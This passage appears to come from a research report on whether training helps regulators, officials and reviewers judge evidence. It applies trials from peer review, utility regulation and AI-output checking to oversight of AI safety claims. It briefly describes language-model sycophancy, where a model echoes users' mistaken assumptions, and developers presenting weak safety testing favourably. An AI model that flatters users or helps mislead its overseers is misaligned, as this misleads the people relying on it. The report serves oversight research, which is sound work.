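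Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one and found that a statistical reviewer improved the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98), whereas training reviewers had no effect on the quality of their reviews. This seems to favour using a specialist, but both trials of statistical reviewers took place at the same Spanish journal, and the earlier one analysed only 43 of its 82 papers. The two results are also hard to compare, because training trials measure the quality of reviews, while these trials measured the quality of papers after authors had responded to the expert's comments. Those authors wanted to be published, and developers who need a regulator's approval have a similar reason to respond.

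Other specialists have not done as well. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial involving 400 papers at the *BMJ* and two related journals. All were reviews of existing research, which depend on a thorough search for earlier studies. For half of them, the editors also invited a librarian or other information specialist to review the paper. Among revised papers returned to the journals, the share with adequately reported searches was 4.4 percentage points higher with a specialist (−2.0 to 10.7), and the risk that a search was biased was practically the same.

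However, the journals rejected 98 papers in the specialist group after review and 70 of the others, a difference of about 14 percentage points (3.9 to 23.8). The specialists may have exposed searches that were too weak to repair. The main measures would have missed that benefit, because a rejected paper has no revised version to assess. Alternatively, an additional critical review may make any paper look worse to an editor. The trial could not show which rejections were correct. It also tested the effect of inviting specialists, not of the reviews themselves, and an expert who declines or does not reply can't improve a paper.

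The statistician may have helped more because statistics affects nearly every part of a medical paper, while a search is only one step. If so, the most useful specialist for an agency would be someone who knows how to test models and can judge every step from test to conclusion. An expert in one subject, such as virology, would be less useful unless the filing depends on that subject. This is a guess based on two kinds of specialist at a handful of journals.

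No trial has compared trained generalists with untrained generalists who can consult a specialist. In AI oversight, trained generalists and specialists would often work together, because specialists are scarce and somebody has to decide which filings they should see. That decision is easier than a full review, because an official needs to notice only one serious fault rather than all nine. A false alarm would take up a few days of a specialist's time, whereas in a full review it could delay a sound product. The *BMJ* trial leaves open the possibility that short training mainly makes people somewhat quicker to object. If so, training would do the least harm at this stage.

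## Trials with regulators, civil servants and politicians

Regulators, legislators and their staff may gain more from a course than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did. Researchers have measured how well officials judge evidence without help and, in a few studies, the effect of training.

### How officials judge evidence without training

Miguel Pereira of the London School of Economics and three colleagues ran experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. According to *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?*, the politicians gave less weight to evidence based on samples of people who were easy to reach, imprecise estimates or correlations. But most still treated unreliable evidence as informative, and when the claimed effect was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence. More professionalised politicians did no better.

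Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, measured which features of a study influence American officials. They showed 1,713 local government employees pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice or staff wellbeing, and asked which, if either, they would recommend. Each description covered 15 features, including the size of the effect, the method of evaluation and the likely political reaction. The researchers varied every feature at random to calculate how much each one mattered on its own.

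| Difference between two programmes | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
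| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points (could be due to chance) |

Officials also rated studies with large effects as more trustworthy, by 0.33 standard deviations, although the researchers had assigned the studies' methods at random. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the description gave the result as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. Developers could exploit this by reporting that a safeguard halves the rate of a rare failure.

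Only 0.7% of the employees Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 72% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People who answer such an email probably care more about research than those who don't, so the typical official may pay even less attention to method.

Officials respond to research quality when somebody explains it. *All a-board* (2023) summarises a trial with more than 2,000 state and local education officials. They also had no preference for experiments over observational studies, but they valued large samples and results from several places. They changed their beliefs more when a study came with a clear description of its design. In the tables that Spohn and colleagues used, "randomised experiment" was a short label among 15 entries. Officials may have ignored it because they had never learned why randomisation matters, which a course can teach. The length of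 the table is probably not the reason, because pilot tests with fewer than 10 entries and with more than 20 gave similar results.

### One day of finance for utility regulators

Many American gas and electricity companies are local monopolies, so a commission in each state decides what return their shareholders may earn. The commission is supposed to allow about as much as investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Finance has a standard formula for this, the capital asset pricing model:

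expected return = safe rate + β × (expected market return − safe rate)

The safe rate is what government bonds pay, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. If bonds pay 3%, the market is expected to return 8%, and a utility has a β of 0.6, its shareholders should earn 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6%.

Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017), in *The Utility of Finance*, compared this formula with about 840 decisions that American and Canadian commissions made between 2005 and 2016. The commissions allowed an average return of 10.1% and chose exactly 10% suspiciously often. The gap between the allowed return and the yield on 20-year government bonds widened from about 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points, although utility shares generally became less risky after 2008. Commissions may have been guarding against blackouts or yielding to the industry, or they may not have known enough finance.

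Azgad-Tromer and Talley studied a one-week workshop on regulation that a centre at the University of Colorado Law School ran for commissioners and their staff in every year but one from 2004 to 2016. In 2008 the organisers added a day on finance, with six hours of lectures and examples from real cases. Azgad-Tromer and Talley counted a commission as trained from the first year in which any of its members or staff attended that day.

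Commissions were not randomly assigned to the workshop, and those that sent people may have differed from the rest. Azgad-Tromer and Talley therefore compared the trained commissions with all untrained commissions, and separately with only those untrained commissions that had attended the workshop at some point. The second comparison is fairer because commissions that attended before 2008 received the rest of the course without the finance. But only six commissions attended before 2008 and never sent anybody to the finance day, while 29 did send somebody. The result therefore depends heavily on how the trained commissions had decided before their training.

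After the finance day, commissions allowed returns that were 0.25 to 0.41 percentage points lower compared with all untrained commissions, and 0.37 to 0.55 points lower compared with workshop participants. The second comparison is fairer, and it produced the only two of the eight estimates that are significant at the 5% level. The larger of these has a confidence interval of about 0.06 to 1.04 points. A commission that would have allowed 10% therefore allowed perhaps 9.5%, which is worth $5 million a year to the customers of a utility with $1 billion of shareholders' money. The reduction was still only a fraction of the gap between the commissions' decisions and the formula.

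The participants seem to have learned that they were allowing too much, but not how to work out the right figure for each company. Under the formula, a commission should allow one point more when a company's risk justifies a return one point higher. Untrained commissions allowed practically nothing extra. Training raised this by an estimated 0.08 points at most, which could easily be due to chance, and the upper end of the widest confidence interval is about 0.23. The test gives no sign that commissions became better at telling risky companies from safe ones, but it is not very sensitive, because the analysis removes all differences between years and with them much of the variation in predicted returns.

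The paper discloses that Talley taught the finance day every year, so the evaluation was not independent. The study also cannot show whether the effect faded, because it counted a commission as trained for all later years even if the person who attended had left. A return closer to the formula is not necessarily better for the public, since a slightly generous return may pay for spare capacity that prevents blackouts.

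### A book, two essays and a lecture in Pakistan

The largest gains come from a trial in Pakistan in which participants worked much harder. They were recruits entering Pakistan's elite civil service, although Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) call them deputy ministers in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, and the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well into their careers. They were 27 years old on average and had recently passed an exam that admits about 200 of 15,000 candidates a year.

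In October 2020 each recruit chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to how economists separate cause from correlation, and a self-help book. A lottery then assigned the books, giving recruits better odds of getting the one they had chosen, and the researchers adjusted for the choice. Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to their job. In March 2021 each group met online, where the best writers presented their essays and the group watched a 30-minute lecture by the book's author, then held a 30-minute discussion. The work counted towards graduation from the civil service academy, and the best writers won vouchers worth $80 to $150. About 90% of the recruits took part, leaving 190 for the analysis.

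Four to six months after the training, recruits who had studied econometrics scored 0.5 standard deviations higher than the other group in the academy's regular public policy assessment (confidence interval 0.2 to 0.8) and 0.8 higher in research methods (0.4 to 1.2). The two groups' teamwork scores were the same. The academy set the exams itself, so the researchers could not have tailored them to the book. But each exam came at the end of an eight-week course that all the recruits took, and the research methods course covered some of the same ideas as the book. The results therefore show that the book and essays helped recruits do well in later study of a related subject, but not how much they would have remembered without that study.

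Mehmood and colleagues also tested whether the recruits would use evidence. In May 2021 they asked the recruits to choose between deworming schoolchildren in one town and building computer laboratories in its schools, a choice that officials of similar rank faced at the time. The researchers recommended the computers, so that nobody would pick deworming just to please them. They then showed everyone a short summary of a randomised trial in which dewormed children earned 13% more per hour up to 20 years later, and asked again.

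Among the recruits trained in econometrics, the share who chose deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while the share in the other group hardly changed. The rise came only from trained recruits who had previously expected an effect smaller than 13%. Those who had expected a larger effect did not become more likely to choose deworming, and had no reason to, since the trial found a smaller effect than they had expected.

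However, the experiment tested whether recruits would act on a randomised trial, not whether they could tell a good trial from a bad one. The summary gave no sample size or margin of error. It also credited deworming with up to three additional years of schooling, which is implausibly large. This was an error, because the two to three additional years in the published trial were years of deworming treatment. A recruit who had learned to question studies might have asked about that figure. The course may instead have taught some recruits to trust any study described as randomised.

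The effects seem to have lasted. Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report that in their official budget work a year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend money for the policy backed by the trial they had seen, and recommended three times as much. Training made no difference to recommendations on renovating schools and orphanages, for which officials had seen no trial.

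These gains are much larger than those from most of the medical courses, probably in part because the recruits had to do more. They read a whole book, wrote about 3,000 words and knew the marks could affect their careers. They were also young and used to exams. A voluntary course of the same length for experienced staff has none of these advantages, unless the agency gives them time for the reading and makes the work count towards their careers.

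### Two hours for local politicians

Pereira also worked with Adam Zelizer of the University of Chicago on a trial with elected politicians, who are harder to recruit and to examine. The trial involved 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026, *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*). Pereira and Zelizer shortened a course by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which gives the Commission scientific advice. The full course includes modules on scientific literacy and on assessing evidence, according to the Commission's *Training for Policymakers to "Work with Evidence"*.

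The trial deals well with the problem that volunteers differ from other people. The invitation offered politicians online courses on two subjects, evidence in policymaking and public participation. They could choose a date but not a subject, which a computer then assigned. The comparison group took the public participation course and learned how to organise citizens' assemblies. Both groups therefore consisted of volunteers who spent the same time online and received the same attention, so if the evidence group did better afterwards, the content of the course is the likely reason.

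*Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, a conference abstract, describes the training as a half-day course, but the trial registry lists both courses as two hours long. Two hours is the better figure because the registry entry is later and more detailed. "Half a day" probably refers loosely to a morning or afternoon session.

The course improved participants' statistical literacy, made them willing to pay more for evidence and increased their interest in working with academics. It also convinced them that finding academic partners was harder than they had thought. Neither the abstract nor the registry entry gives the size of these gains. With about 75 people in each group, a difference must be at least roughly a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, or somewhat less if the researchers adjust for earlier answers. The true gains could be smaller, because a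 small trial may produce significant results only when chance exaggerates the effect.

Seven months later, Pereira and Zelizer invited participants to join a platform that links policymakers with researchers. The invitation appeared unconnected with the course, and participants did not know that anyone was watching their response, so they had no reason to give the answer the teachers wanted. But the response measures interest in research, which politicians can keep after forgetting course content such as what a margin of error is. The abstract does not report how many in each group accepted, so it is unclear whether any effect lasted seven months.

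The two researchers registered the trial in July 2026, a year and a half after it ended, so the registration cannot show which outcomes they planned to measure. The trial shows that two hours of training can teach elected politicians something about statistics, but not that they made better decisions as a result. No study has yet tested whether a course of this length improves decisions.

### Passing on one finding

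Some trials have changed what governments do without teaching officials any skill. In the best known, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities, whose yearly convention many mayors attend. According to Columbia Business School, they invited half of the mayors of 1,818 municipalities to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The research network J-PAL describes the session as a 30-minute lecture on trials in which such letters had increased on-time payment, followed by 15 minutes of questions and a printed summary.

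The researchers telephoned participants and municipal tax officials 15 to 24 months later. The 45 minutes of teaching had increased the probability that a municipality sent reminder letters by 10 percentage points, or about a third, which implies a rise from around 30% to around 40%. The 10-point gain is more than twice the median gain from medical courses.

The policy was easy to adopt, which helps to explain the result. Reminder letters are cheap, a tax office can send them without new staff, and few voters object to them. The mayors only had to remember one recommendation and pass it on to the right department. They did not need to be able to judge the trials, because the researchers had already chosen ones they considered sound. In a separate experiment, mayors paid to learn the results of evaluations and gave more weight to larger studies, but did not distinguish between studies from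 rich and poor countries.

Another approach is to build relationships between officials and researchers. An experiment with the US Congress put randomly selected offices in touch with scholars of child and family policy, who could answer their questions about current issues. Staff in these offices later valued research more for understanding issues than staff in the other offices did, and their members introduced bills that drew more on research. This approach gives offices access to specialists more than it trains their staff, and they may lose most of the benefit if the contact ends.

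In a trial on AI policy, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and a think tank emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators, varying whether the message contained a story or expert information. Both drew more interest than a neutral message, for example in clicks on the links, and stories worked at least as well as expert information. The trial measured legislators' attention, which an organiser needs before training can start, but attention alone doesn't help a legislator judge a claim. If stories attract as much interest as expert information, legislators may also hear more from whoever has the best story.

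### A conclusion or the ability to judge

The Brazilian mayors learned that reminder letters work. They can use that knowledge when deciding whether to send such letters, but it won't help them judge a claim that nobody has checked for them, such as when a software company offers them a tax system and supports its claims with a before-and-after comparison. A conclusion can be passed on in a half-hour briefing, but building judgement takes longer, and a different kind of test is needed to show whether training has improved it.

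That test needs new claims, some sound and some weak, because officials who have only become more trusting will accept more of both.

By this standard, the evidence on officials is thin.

| Participants | What they received | What changed | Evidence of better judgement on new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility commissions | One day of finance within a one-week workshop | Allowed returns fell by 0.25 to 0.55 points | None, since returns did not follow risk more closely |
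| Pakistani recruits | Book, two essays, presentations, lecture and discussion | Exams up 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, more support for a policy backed by a trial | Indirect, from the research methods exam |
| European local politicians | Two-hour online course | Higher statistical literacy and demand for evidence | Some, from literacy questions |
| Brazilian mayors | 45-minute session and a printed summary | 10 points more likely to send reminder letters | Not tested |
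| Congressional offices | Contact with researchers | More use of research in bills | Not tested |

A second Pakistani trial could fill much of this gap. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered a trial in which tax officers take either the econometrics course or an unrelated one. Half of all the officers then receive a one-page summary of a randomised trial in which reminder letters raised tax collection. The other half receive a summary of a correlational study that reaches the same conclusion. If the course builds judgement, trained officers should respond strongly to the randomised trial and little or not at all to the correlational study. If it only makes them more impressed by research, they should respond to both. The researchers can also measure the effect on the letters officers send and the tax their districts collect. The 2023 slides list 230 participants and describe data collection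 as complete, but the registry entry lists no results.

A similar design would suit AI oversight. An agency could write two versions of a safety claim with the same conclusion, one based on thorough testing by outsiders and the other on a few attempts by the developer's staff. It could then give each official, trained or untrained, one version at random. The agency could also use Spohn and colleagues' method, varying the number of attempts, the tester's access and the size of the claimed improvement, to check whether a course makes officials pay more attention to the first two and less to the third.

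The lecture in the Brazilian trial recommended a policy that works, and no group of mayors heard an equally polished lecture for a useless one. Weak evidence of a large effect persuades politicians as much as strong evidence, so the useless policy might have spread just as well. Until a trial includes that comparison, a successful briefing should not count as evidence of better oversight. A developer could use the same 45 minutes to persuade officials that its safeguards are sound.

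Briefings are still the right tool when a trustworthy specialist has already made the judgement. For example, if an outside tester breaks a safeguard that several developers use, officials at every agency can learn in a half-hour session to stop accepting claims that rely on it, without repeating the test themselves. Legislators often need only such conclusions, because they vote on rules and seldom assess individual systems. Auditors and regulators who read filings also need to judge for themselves, because each new filing contains claims that no outside specialist has examined yet.

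### Where politics limits training

Politicians may also understand evidence correctly and still decide against it, sometimes with good reason, since voters elect them to weigh values as well as facts. But their views can distort how they read the facts. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave Danish politicians performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and asked which had done better. Some saw the suppliers labelled only as A and B, while others learned that one was public and the other private. The researchers had already asked the politicians which kind of provider they preferred, so they could measure how far this preference affected the reading of unambiguous numbers.

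*Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, an article on Good Authority, where political scientists explain their work, reports that the more figures the politicians received, the more their earlier views influenced their answers. About 1,000 ordinary Danes reacted in much the same way. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome these preferences.

Asking politicians to justify their answers did not help either. When Christensen and Moynihan repeated the experiment but had participants write an argument for their answer, members of the public relied less on their attitudes, while politicians relied on them more. Politicians are used to defending a position and may have taken the task as a request to do so. An agency that makes officials justify their decisions in writing should therefore check that they also set out what would count against their view. This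 caution applies most to elected politicians, as the experiment did not test regulators or their staff.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Strong research changed their views, weak research had little effect, and the quality of the research mattered more than the officials' ideology. The results may differ because Danish politicians have firm views on private provision of public services, while the American officials may have cared less about the policies in their experiment. If so, training should have more effect on questions that have not yet become partisan, such as how many attempts a test needs, than on those that are already more political, such as whether to slow down AI development.

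Elections affect decisions even on technical matters. Azgad-Tromer and Talley found that fully elected utility commissions allowed returns about 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than fully appointed ones, at least twice the effect of the finance day. The difference remained after they accounted for training. They suggest that elected commissioners worry about voters who pay the bills, or that the industry finds them harder to influence. But political pressure also makes it safer for commissioners to be generous to the company, because a blackout is a political disaster for a commission, while customers hardly notice slightly high bills.

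An AI regulator may face similar pressures. If the regulator sends a filing back, the developer will complain at once, perhaps to a minister, whereas any harm from accepting a weak claim may come years later or not at all. A course can show an official that the developer's testers did not try hard enough, but it can't protect the official from pressure from a minister. In Pereira and Zelizer's trial, training similarly raised politicians' demand for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it.

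Managers have some influence over these incentives. In a report for the Joint Research Centre, Keizer, Almeida and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence-based policy needs leaders who ask for evidence, even when it challenges their beliefs. The recruits in Pakistan had such encouragement, because the academy's director announced the assignments and the marks counted. Most courses for officials end when participants return to work, and whether they use what they learned then depends partly on what their superiors ask. If the head of an agency asks only when a review will be finished, staff who have learned to look for missing tests have little reason to do so.

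## Training people to check the output of AI systems

The trials with officials tested how well they use human-written research. Another group of trials, mostly from 2025 and 2026, tests whether training helps people notice when an AI system gives a wrong answer.

Checking one answer is a different task from judging a safety claim. A doctor who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis can compare it with the patient's test results. A safety claim covers millions of answers the system has not yet given, so an official can't settle it by checking one answer and has to judge whether the developer's tests represent the others. Someone good at catching wrong diagnoses may still overlook weak elicitation, where testers don't do enough to bring out what the system can do.

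The trials are still relevant to overseers. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise a 300-page filing has to notice when the summary is wrong. A developer may also argue that its system is safe because a trained person checks the output, and these trials give an idea of how well that safeguard works.

The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong.

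### Physicians who had already taken the course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received its ordinary recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

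Physicians who received the ordinary recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

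Twenty hours is longer than most courses for officials, but it was not enough to protect these physicians. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because it had no untrained group. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points to the same errors, the course prevented more than half of the damage, and if they would have lost 14, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, can't show this either, because all 60 of its participants had taken AI training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes only from single studies or studies with limited designs.

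No published trial seems to have compared trained and untrained physicians on the same flawed advice. The trials with an untrained group used school pupils and online volunteers.

### More accurate or only more distrustful

As with filings, a lesson about AI errors may only make people more suspicious of everything. To check for this, researchers need the hit rate H, the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects, and the false alarm rate F, the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Psychologists combine them in a measure called sensitivity:

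d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

Even before training, people are often poor at telling good AI advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants made decisions with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its right advice, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3. They responded correctly to the advice in 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all of it. Richer ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

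Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, or only a general introduction. The full text took about four minutes to read. All the pupils then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong, and chose whether to use each solution.

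| | Read the full text | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored right suggestions | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Responded correctly overall | 57% | 62% |
| d′, calculated from the group averages | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The small fall in accepted errors could easily be due to chance, while the rise in ignored right answers was statistically significant. The text made pupils more distrustful but no more accurate. With 36 pupils, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but the point estimates show none. Distrust does more harm as AI systems improve. If only one suggestion in ten had been wrong and the pupils had behaved the same way, those who read the full text would have responded correctly 62% of the time and the others 77%.

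Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, in which a short warning that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced people's reliance on its errors. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both excessive and insufficient reliance. Participants in these experiments mostly worked with simulated systems, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust chatbots differently.

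Later work only partly confirms these results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, for example, reports an experiment in which people classified images of cells with help from a simulated AI system that was wrong about one type of image. People misclassified 4% of those images without AI and 35% with it, or 32% if they had been told beforehand that it could make mistakes. The warning therefore made almost no difference while the advice was on the screen. It helped more in the second phase, when the advice was gone. People who had been warned then misclassified 15% of the same type of image, compared with 24% for those who had not. An official who has read a mistaken AI summary may likewise carry the mistake into later work, and a warning may reduce that effect without removing it.

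The best result for a lesson comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). In a French school, 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop, and 40 others did not. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. For half of the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information and so tended to produce a poor answer.

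When pupils had used one of these poor prompts, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time and the others 28%. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and scored 11.4 out of 20 for their own answers, compared with 10.3. They accepted good prompts about as often as the others, so there was no sign of general distrust. Their sensitivity to good and bad prompts was higher (0.53 against 0.28), but this difference could be due to chance. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The comparison also leaves out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test.

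Practice may explain why the workshop did better than the Estonian text, but the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

Users can also introduce errors themselves, because language models tend to agree with what people tell them (sycophancy). In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. People who began with a worse ranking received worse advice. Everyone then watched a video on AI literacy, and a randomly chosen group also learned how to prompt against sycophancy, for instance by leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism. Afterwards, the model was less likely to copy this group's mistakes in exactly the same position, but it repeated just as many of them, and the group's final rankings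 were no more accurate than the other group's. Because both groups watched the video, the trial measures only the effect of the additional training.

Questionnaires would have missed most of this. Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how pupils described their use of AI and how well they did. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took a role-playing lesson scored higher than a control group on an AI-literacy scale, but not on the scale's items about AI persuasion.

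Ignoring good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a larger gain, in which a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that physicians have learned to use AI better, but it does show how much accuracy physicians could lose if a course taught them to ignore the model.

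### Spotting AI-generated faces three weeks later

Only training people to spot AI-generated faces has shown a clear gain in accuracy that lasted for weeks. Researchers at the University of Southampton developed a 15-to-20-minute session called DISCERN-AI. Well-proportioned, familiar-looking features suggest that a face is AI-generated, but people tend to take them as signs of a human face. In the session, participants learn to correct such mistakes, to use helpful clues, such as the distinctiveness of real faces, and to ignore others, such as smooth skin.

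*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments, with 661 people in total, on training people to tell real faces from generated ones. Without the training, people did worse than chance because they took many generated faces for real ones. With it, they did better than chance. Two of the experiments used a shortened version of the training and tested people again after 20 days, when they still did better than chance. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), trained people caught more generated faces and also rejected fewer real ones, so they had become more accurate and not just more suspicious.

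Other training has been less successful at helping people tell real faces from generated ones. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a randomised trial with 184 people, training improved overall accuracy by 2.79 percentage points compared with a control group, but made people worse at recognising real faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues gave people a five-minute lesson on visible flaws, such as a badly drawn hairline. Ordinary viewers who took the lesson caught 51% of generated faces, compared with 31% in a separate group without it. The published sensitivity scores imply that the share of real faces mistaken for generated ones also rose, from about 46% to 51%, so the lesson only raised performance from below chance to chance. Gray and colleagues did not test whether the effect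 lasted.

The content of such lessons can go out of date quickly. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that a software update or a different prompt can remove visual flaws. Gray and colleagues used a newer image generator than most earlier studies, and untrained viewers did worse with it. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, therefore taught 45 people to look at general qualities such as symmetry and memorability, and average accuracy nearly doubled. These qualities may stay useful for longer, but Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that the team does not yet know whether the training works on other generators or how long it lasts. The 20-day result comes from faces made by StyleGAN2, an older generator.

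Teaching people to tell real faces from fake ones is also much easier than teaching them to check safety claims. A teacher can show hundreds of faces in an hour and immediately say which are real. The questions in the forecasting tournament also had definite answers, though these came later.

| Training | Participants | What changed | Accuracy or distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours on language models | 44 physicians | Still misled by planted errors | Unknown, no untrained group |
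| Four-minute text | 36 pupils | Ignored more right answers | More distrust |
| Two-hour workshop | 116 pupils | More follow-up questions, slightly better answers | Slightly more accurate |
| Prompting against sycophancy | 60 adults | Fewer exact copies of their mistakes | No gain in accuracy |
| 15 to 20 minutes on faces | 661 people | Better than chance, even after 20 days | More accurate |

### Why better models make checking harder to teach

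Many users of AI systems in 2026 rarely see an error. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists, or 2.3%. This is good for patients, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. But at this error rate, someone who checks 20 outputs a week will see a wrong one about every two weeks, compared with five a week if the system were wrong a quarter of the time.

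The remaining errors also tend to be harder to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was off by four points, 41% when it was off by three and 29% when it was off by two. Even when they recognised a bad rating, they rarely changed their own. If the person who checks 20 outputs a week also notices only 29% of the errors, they will notice one about every eight weeks and get no feedback on the others unless those come to light in some other way.

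When errors are rare, a checker's objections are also less likely to be correct. Suppose a trained checker rejects half of all wrong outputs and a tenth of all right ones. If 25 of every 100 outputs are wrong, the checker rejects about 12 wrong and 8 right ones, so most objections are justified. If only two are wrong, the checker rejects one wrong output and about ten right ones. A checker who is mistaken in about nine objections out of ten will probably stop objecting.

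Many courses tell people to check an AI system's sources, but this can fail too. The 46 physicians in the 2026 trial rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice more often than when they thought none did (77% versus 34%), but resisted wrong advice far less often (35% versus 92%). Physicians who already liked an answer may have judged its sources more favourably, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

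People may also lose the skill that checking depends on. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in bowel examinations. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using it. This is a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the fall.

Trainers can plant errors when an AI system makes too few for trainees to practise on. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in their study because, at the pathologists' error rate, their 264 case readings would have contained about six, too few for their test. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, cites older experiments in which people who had met a system's errors during training checked its output more carefully later. Those experiments measured checking, however, and more checking does not always lead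 to better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, although the system was performing as well as expected.

A course with many planted errors may teach people that errors are common. To limit this, a trainer can tell participants the real error rate, include plenty of sound outputs, and give feedback on wrongly rejected answers as well as missed errors. Trainers also need to replace the planted errors regularly. Most of the recent trials of lessons used GPT-4o or other models from 2024, and officials who practise on those models' mistakes may learn to look for faults that current models seldom make.

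An overseer can ask for the same figures when a developer claims that trained staff will catch a system's mistakes. The developer should be able to report what share of planted errors the staff caught, how subtle those errors were, how many correct outputs the staff rejected, and whether the test came after months of work in which almost every output was right.

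## What a briefing, a short course and a year-long programme are likely to achieve

No trial has tested whether a course helps officials find the weak points in an AI safety claim. An agency choosing between a briefing, a short course and a longer programme can still roughly estimate their effects from results in peer review, medicine and government, as long as it separates measured figures from assumed ones.

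The outcome to estimate is the share of serious flaws in a safety claim that an overseer finds. A flaw is serious if it would justify sending the filing back, for example because the testers made too few attempts or the developer has quietly redefined a threshold. Four numbers determine how much of a course's effect remains when a filing arrives:

lasting gain = E × R × V × U

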